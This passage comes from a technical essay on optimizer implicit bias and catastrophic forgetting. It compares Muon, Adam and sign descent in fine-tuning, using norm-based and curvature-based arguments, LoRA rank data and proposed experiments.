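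The larger problem is that with a single example, idealized Muon is only gradient descent with a different step length, so a one-example model cannot represent the difference between the two. That difference matters in practice, since gradient descent caused much more forgetting than Muon in the GPT-2 experiments of Liu and colleagues.

A direct test would be to pretrain one model with Signum and another with Adam, then fine-tune copies of each with Signum, Adam and Muon separately. If sign descent is a good stand-in for Adam, Signum and Adam should be nearly interchangeable, and both should fine-tune these models better than Muon. If Signum fine-tuned the Adam-pretrained model as badly as Muon does, the max-norm could not explain Adam's advantage.

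### From one example to a pretrained model

Underdetermined regression has more weights than constraints, but pretraining usually has more predictions than weights. NanoChat made about 20 predictions per parameter during training, and its loss stayed well above zero. Fine-tuning is closer to underdetermined regression. Llama 2-7B has 7 billion weights, and its 100,000 mathematics sequences contain at most 1,024 tokens each, or about 100 million in total. But the model saw each example only once and was not trained to an exact fit.

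A deep network can compute the same function with many different sets of weights, however much data it has seen. The optimizer can therefore still affect which set training reaches, as in the two-layer models, and counting predictions cannot rule this out. But a least-norm result for a one-layer model does not identify that set.

The starting point is another difference. A multi-layer linear network cannot learn if all its weights start at zero, because the gradient of each layer contains the other layers as factors. Transformers start from random weights, and in one-layer regression part of the starting weights survives training. Weight decay can remove it. With a decay strength of $\lambda$, SignGD becomes

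$$W_{t+1} = (1 - \eta_t\lambda)\,W_t - \eta_t \operatorname{sign}(G_t).$$

With a single training example, the sign step can only add multiples of $\operatorname{sign}(x)^\top$ to each row, so weight decay shrinks any other part of the weights towards zero. Take $x = (3,1)$, $y = 4$ and the starting weights $(1,-3)$. Without decay, SignGD ends at $(2,-2)$. With a small decay and step sizes that meet the earlier conditions, it ends at $(1,1)$, the solution it would reach from zero. By the same argument, idealized Muon ends at $(1.2, 0.4)$.

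This makes the zero start less artificial than it looks, but the leftover part shrinks slowly. With a learning rate of 0.001 and $\lambda = 0.1$, it takes about 10,000 steps, nearly half of NanoChat's 21,400 pretraining steps, to fall to 37 per cent of its original size.

Weight decay also provides the most general link between real optimizers and their native norms. If no step is longer than $\eta_t$ in some norm, then

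$$\|W_{t+1}\| \le (1 - \eta_t\lambda)\|W_t\| + \eta_t,$$

which pushes the norm of the weights down whenever it exceeds $1/\lambda$. According to Gronich and Vardi, Xie and Li (2024) proved a corresponding result for AdamW: if training converges, the limit satisfies the first-order conditions for the lowest loss under a cap on the largest weight. Qu and colleagues cite a similar result for Muon and the spectral norm (Chen and colleagues, 2026).

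But a cap is much weaker than a least-norm result. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the cap on each weight is 10. In the example above, $(1,1)$, $(1.2, 0.4)$ and $(-2, 10)$ all fit exactly and fall within the cap, so the cap alone doesn't pick out one of them.

The stable ranks of trained networks partly support this premise. The averages that Liu and colleagues measured in GPT-2 correspond to a spectral norm of about 9 per cent of the Frobenius norm for Muon and 12 per cent for AdamW. Muon's ratio is smaller, as its native norm would suggest, but the one-example model cannot produce this difference.

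The difference may also depend on the data. Beneventano and colleagues report that AdamW lowered the stable rank of a small language model but not of a small image model, while Muon preserved it in both. They call this only directional evidence. In the one section that humans wrote, they warn that AI-assisted research "can make a project appear more settled than it is".

To test the premise, we could pretrain several models with each optimizer to the same loss, varying the random initialization, the learning-rate schedule and the weight decay. For each weight matrix, we would divide the max-norm and the spectral norm by the Frobenius norm, so that rescaling the matrix has no effect. If the premise is right, the max-norm ratio should be smaller with Adam and the spectral ratio smaller with Muon. The premise would fail if changing the schedule or the weight decay affected these ratios more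 than changing the optimizer did.

### Can any norm describe implicit bias in deep networks?

There is a more general objection to explaining deep networks through norms. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, showed that training can move away from the least-norm solution in every norm at once. Their example is a 2 × 2 matrix with three known entries:

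$$W = \begin{pmatrix} w_{11} & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The entry $w_{11}$ is free, so setting it to zero still fits the data exactly. The resulting matrix has a max-norm of 1, a spectral norm of 1 and a Frobenius norm of 1.41.

Now write $W$ as a product of several square matrices, as in a deep linear network, and train them by gradient descent with infinitesimal steps. If the layers start small and balanced and their product has a positive determinant, the determinant stays positive throughout training:

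$$w_{11}w_{22} - w_{12}w_{21} > 0.$$

Training brings $w_{12}w_{21}$ close to 1 and $w_{22}$ close to 0, so $w_{11}$ has to grow without limit. When the off-diagonal entries are 1 and $w_{22}$ is 0.01, $w_{11}$ is above 100. Every norm of the matrix therefore grows to infinity, even though an exact solution with small norm exists. The matrix also approaches rank one, so rank describes the outcome better than any norm does.

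Vardi and Shamir (2021) reached a related conclusion for ReLU networks, which Gronich and Vardi describe as an impossibility result for regression with the squared loss. Even for a single ReLU neuron, no useful function of the weights alone says exactly which solution gradient descent will reach. Gronich and Vardi have since extended this line of work to Adam in classification. Their simplest network multiplies one linear unit by a chain of single weights:

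$$f(x) = b_1b_2\cdots b_{L-1}\,(u_1x_1 + u_2x_2).$$

They train it on two examples with the same label, using a constant or slowly shrinking learning rate. Changing only the starting weights moves the final direction continuously through a whole region. A function minimized at all these endpoints would have to be flat across the region. Other pairs of examples extend the argument to all possible weights, so the function must be constant everywhere and cannot favor one solution over another. For wider linear networks, they prove that no convex function works except a constant, which rules out every squared norm.

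These results rule out a norm that exactly predicts the endpoint of every run, but they are compatible with average tendencies, such as Muon producing a higher stable rank than AdamW. The theorem about Adam also concerns the limit as the loss tends to zero. Gronich and Vardi trained on digit images until the loss reached $10^{-10}$ or lower, or for up to a million steps. Language-model pretraining stops much earlier, so the theorems that identify or rule out a norm do not apply directly.

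Later work has tended to describe the path of training as well as its endpoint. Springer and colleagues use the number of learned features, and Gronich and Vardi use a margin that depends on the training run. Under either description, knowing only which optimizer was used for pretraining would not be enough to choose the right one for fine-tuning.

### Native norms and curvature as measures of harm

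In one-layer regression, native norms give only an upper bound on the damage, and the optimizer that does less damage is the same for all pretrained weights that fit the old example. The premise that native norms measure damage therefore needs support from deeper networks. Liu and colleagues give the most developed argument for it, which centers on curvature.

They start from the curvature formula $\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the pretraining loss. They then replace $H$ with the average product of the gradient with itself. For one layer with input $x$, the gradient is $\delta x^\top$, where $\delta$ measures how sensitive the loss is to each of the layer's outputs. Treating the two parts as independent gives

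$$H \approx \mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top] \otimes \mathbb{E}[xx^\top],$$

where $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of the first matrix by the whole of the second. Finally, they drop the factor that contains $\delta$, which treats a change in any output as equally harmful. What remains is the average of $\tfrac12\|\Delta W x\|_2^2$ over pretraining inputs.

So far, the argument describes the harm in terms of the inputs $x$, without using any norm of $\Delta W$. To bring in a norm, it assumes that the change affects pretraining inputs about as strongly as its norm allows. This assumption can fail completely in regression, where Muon's correction does no damage if the old and new inputs are perpendicular. In a transformer, complete separation is less likely because fine-tuning and pretraining texts share many words and patterns. Liu and colleagues also cite earlier work that examined this kind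 of alignment for the spectral norm, but during pretraining, not fine-tuning.

The theorem also applies to norms other than the max-norm. For an Adam-pretrained model, it requires a fine-tuning optimizer that measures the layer's input by its $\ell_1$ norm, but it leaves considerable freedom in how the optimizer measures the output. Measuring the output by its Euclidean length gives a norm equal to the length of the longest column of $\Delta W$. Steepest descent in this norm rescales each column of the gradient to length 1. By the theorem, fine-tuning an Adam-pretrained model with this optimizer should cause as little forgetting as sign descent, up to a constant factor. If low forgetting depended on the max-norm itself, this optimizer should cause more forgetting than sign descent. Comparing the two optimizers would help to separate the two accounts.

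Curvature can also explain the harm from a mismatched optimizer, without native norms. Suppose the pretraining loss has a curvature of 100 along one weight and 1 along another. The changes $(0.1, 1)$ and $(1, 0.1)$ have the same max-norm and the same Euclidean length, but the first raises the loss by 1 and the second by about 50. On this account, a mismatched optimizer does more harm if it moves the weights further in steep directions. Watts and colleagues changed the curvature through pretraining and found less forgetting, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. They did not test whether curvature explains the difference between Adam and Muon.

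Li and colleagues offer a third measure, based on the model's outputs. If the margin-to-spread ratio of a prediction is $\rho$ and the incorrect scores have standard deviation $\kappa$, they add independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every score. On average, the fraction of incorrect tokens that stay below the correct one is at least

$$\frac{\rho^2}{\rho^2 + 1 + 2\sigma^2/\kappa^2}.$$

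When $\sigma = \kappa$, this guarantees 57 per cent for a ratio of 2 and 84 per cent for a ratio of 4. The formula contains no weight norm and no term for the fine-tuning optimizer.

This fits the finding that Muon-pretrained models are more fragile even under random noise, which is hard to explain with native norms. If a layer has $m$ outputs and we add independent noise of variance $s^2$ to its weights, the average of $\tfrac12\|Nx\|_2^2$ for the noise matrix $N$ is $\tfrac12 ms^2\|x\|_2^2$, so the spectral norm of the noise has no separate effect on this average. But general fragility cannot explain why the best fine-tuning optimizer sometimes changes with the pretraining optimizer. Native norms might still explain this.

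To compare the explanations, we could fine-tune Adam-pretrained and Muon-pretrained models with both optimizers, save the updates, rescale each one to several sizes, and measure the rise in pretraining loss. If the premise is right, the max-norm should predict that rise better in the Adam-pretrained model, and the spectral norm should predict it better in the Muon-pretrained one. The premise would fail if the same norm were better in both models, or if adding the norms to curvature didn't improve the prediction.

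### Rank, step size and LoRA

The bound on the inflation factor grows in proportion to the rank, while the factor's typical values in the LoRA stand-in grow slowly. The measured curves don't consistently match either pattern, because Muon fell behind Adam at high ranks only on mathematics.

With a frozen Gaussian $A$, the inflation factor has the same distribution for every input and every target, so at a given rank the typical inflation should be the same for mathematics and code. If mismatch is milder on code, as Qu and colleagues suggest, the inflation factor doesn't explain why.

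Step size is a rival explanation. The table shows the learning rates that Qu and colleagues selected for mathematics, in units of 0.0001.

| Fine-tuning | Muon | Adam | Muon ÷ Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 2 | 7 | 10 | 0.7 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| LoRA, rank 512 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Full | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |

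As the rank rose from 2 to 512, the best learning rate fell 10-fold for Muon and 14-fold for Adam. This is probably because a higher rank adds more terms to the product $BA$, so the same learning rate changes the model's weights more. The forgetting experiment used one learning rate at every rank, so the rapid forgetting at high ranks could come from larger weight changes rather than from rank itself.

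Step size might account for much of Muon's poor result in full fine-tuning, but it doesn't explain the rank curve, because Muon still fell behind at ranks 128 to 512, where the selected learning rates were equal. So although Muon does worse in both high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning, the ratio of the learning rates differs between the two.

Qu and colleagues also cite their experiments with LoRA variants as evidence that larger updates make mismatch worse. One variant, rsLoRA, multiplies the adapter by $\alpha/\sqrt r$ instead of $\alpha/r$, where $\alpha$ is a fixed setting, which raises the factor from 2 to 5.7 in their experiments. On T5-Base, rsLoRA raised Adam's average score from 88.93 to 89.11 but lowered the score of Muon with Polar Express from 89.20 to 89.12. These differences are smaller than most of the variation between seeds on single tasks. Tuning also halved Muon's learning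 rate on four of the five tasks, which offset part of the larger factor. The result is too small and too confounded to show that larger updates caused the drop in Muon's score.

They suggest that LoRA might also help because Muon's bias can shape the new matrices $A$ and $B$ while the pretrained weights stay frozen. The adapters do show this bias. At rank 8, their stable rank was about 6 to 7 under Muon and 3 to 5 under Adam. But freezing alone cannot be the cause. The Llama experiments used no weight decay, and without it, full fine-tuning takes the same steps whether we train the weights directly or freeze $W_0$ and train a correction $\Delta$. Any benefit from LoRA must therefore come from the factorization into $B$ and $A$, the limited rank, or the resulting size of the update.

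Higher LoRA ranks generally gave a better tradeoff in the matched GPT-2 runs of Liu and colleagues, which is a further reason for doubt. A low rank could still reduce mismatch, because the benefit might appear only after a switch. But that benefit would have to outweigh the worse tradeoff that lower ranks generally gave in the matched runs.

An experiment could vary rank and update size separately. At each rank, we would train with both optimizers until the weight change reached the same set of sizes, then compare learning and forgetting at each size. If the bound correctly explains the harm from a mismatch, that harm should grow with rank at a fixed size and nearly disappear at rank one. Large harm at rank one would be strong evidence against this explanation, especially with $A$ frozen as in the stand-in. The lowest rank that Qu and colleagues tested was 2.

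### Four uses of a minimal model

How closely a simple model must resemble a transformer depends on what we use it to show. The resemblance matters least when we only want to show that an effect is possible. In *Linear Attention Is (Maybe) All You Need*, Ahn and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers without softmax or other nonlinearities to solve regression problems. These models reproduced several features of real transformer training, including Adam's advantage over stochastic gradient descent. Language and nonlinear layers are therefore not necessary for that advantage, although they may contribute to it in real models. Orvieto and Gower's later nine-dimensional example shows that they are not necessary for the gap between Adam and Signum either. Qu and colleagues likewise prove that two optimizers can fit the same data exactly and reach different weights.

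A minimal model can also refute a general claim. It only has to fall within the claim's scope, so it doesn't need to resemble a transformer. Razin and Cohen's 2 × 2 matrix example refutes the claim that gradient descent on deep linear networks always minimizes some norm. Similarly, one-example regression refutes the claim that different implicit biases are enough to make the matched optimizer safer.

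Proposing a mechanism is more demanding, because the same mechanism must then turn up in the real system. A dispute about in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights, illustrates the difficulty. One gradient step from zero on the pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ leads to the prediction

$$\eta\sum_i y_i\,\langle x_i, x\rangle$$

for a new input $x$. An attention layer without softmax can compute this sum. Von Oswald and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, found that small transformers trained on regression problems learned to do something very similar.

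*Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2024) questioned whether this extends to language models trained on natural text. In tests with LLaMA-7B, in-context learning and gradient descent changed the model's output probabilities differently. The two methods also differed in how sensitive they were to the order of the examples, which doesn't affect the sum above. The mechanism was possible and occurred in the small models, but Shen and colleagues concluded that its role in pretrained language models was still an open hypothesis.

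The linear memory of Li and colleagues is a more recent proposal that includes a measurement, the margin-to-spread ratio, which researchers can repeat in real models. Li and colleagues point out that the model assumes random, unstructured facts and that with other data "the optimizer ordering may differ". The evidence is correlational, since no experiment has changed the ratio without changing the rest of the model. No one has run a comparable test of the inflation factor of Qu and colleagues. Researchers could compute it from the inputs to each layer during fine-tuning and check whether it is larger on tasks where Muon does badly.

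Predicting the size of an effect is the hardest use, but simple models have sometimes managed it. Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, studied ridge regression on features derived from large image networks. A classical formula, generalized cross-validation, estimates the error on new data as

$$\frac{\text{training error}}{(1 - p/N)^2},$$

where $N$ is the number of examples and $p$ the effective number of parameters in use. With a training error of 0.1, 1,000 examples and 500 effective parameters, the estimate is 0.4. The formula gave accurate predictions on real images, while most of the other theoretical analyses they tested missed even the qualitative behaviour. The success applies to regression on the networks' features, not to fine-tuning the networks themselves.

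Li and colleagues can predict a size within their own model. To leading order, gradient descent's margin-to-spread ratio divided by Muon's after one step is

$$\frac{3\pi}{8}\Big(1 - \frac{9}{10\gamma}\Big),$$

where $\gamma$ is the number of facts per dimension. This reaches 1 at $\gamma \approx 6$, close to the crossover at about 5 in their simulations. It doesn't predict the crossover in language models, which varied widely with model size and task.

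The formulas of Qu and colleagues don't yet predict the size of the mismatch effect either. To turn an inflation factor into a loss of accuracy or a rise in perplexity, we would also need to know how much change the pretrained network tolerates, and the linear model doesn't determine that amount.
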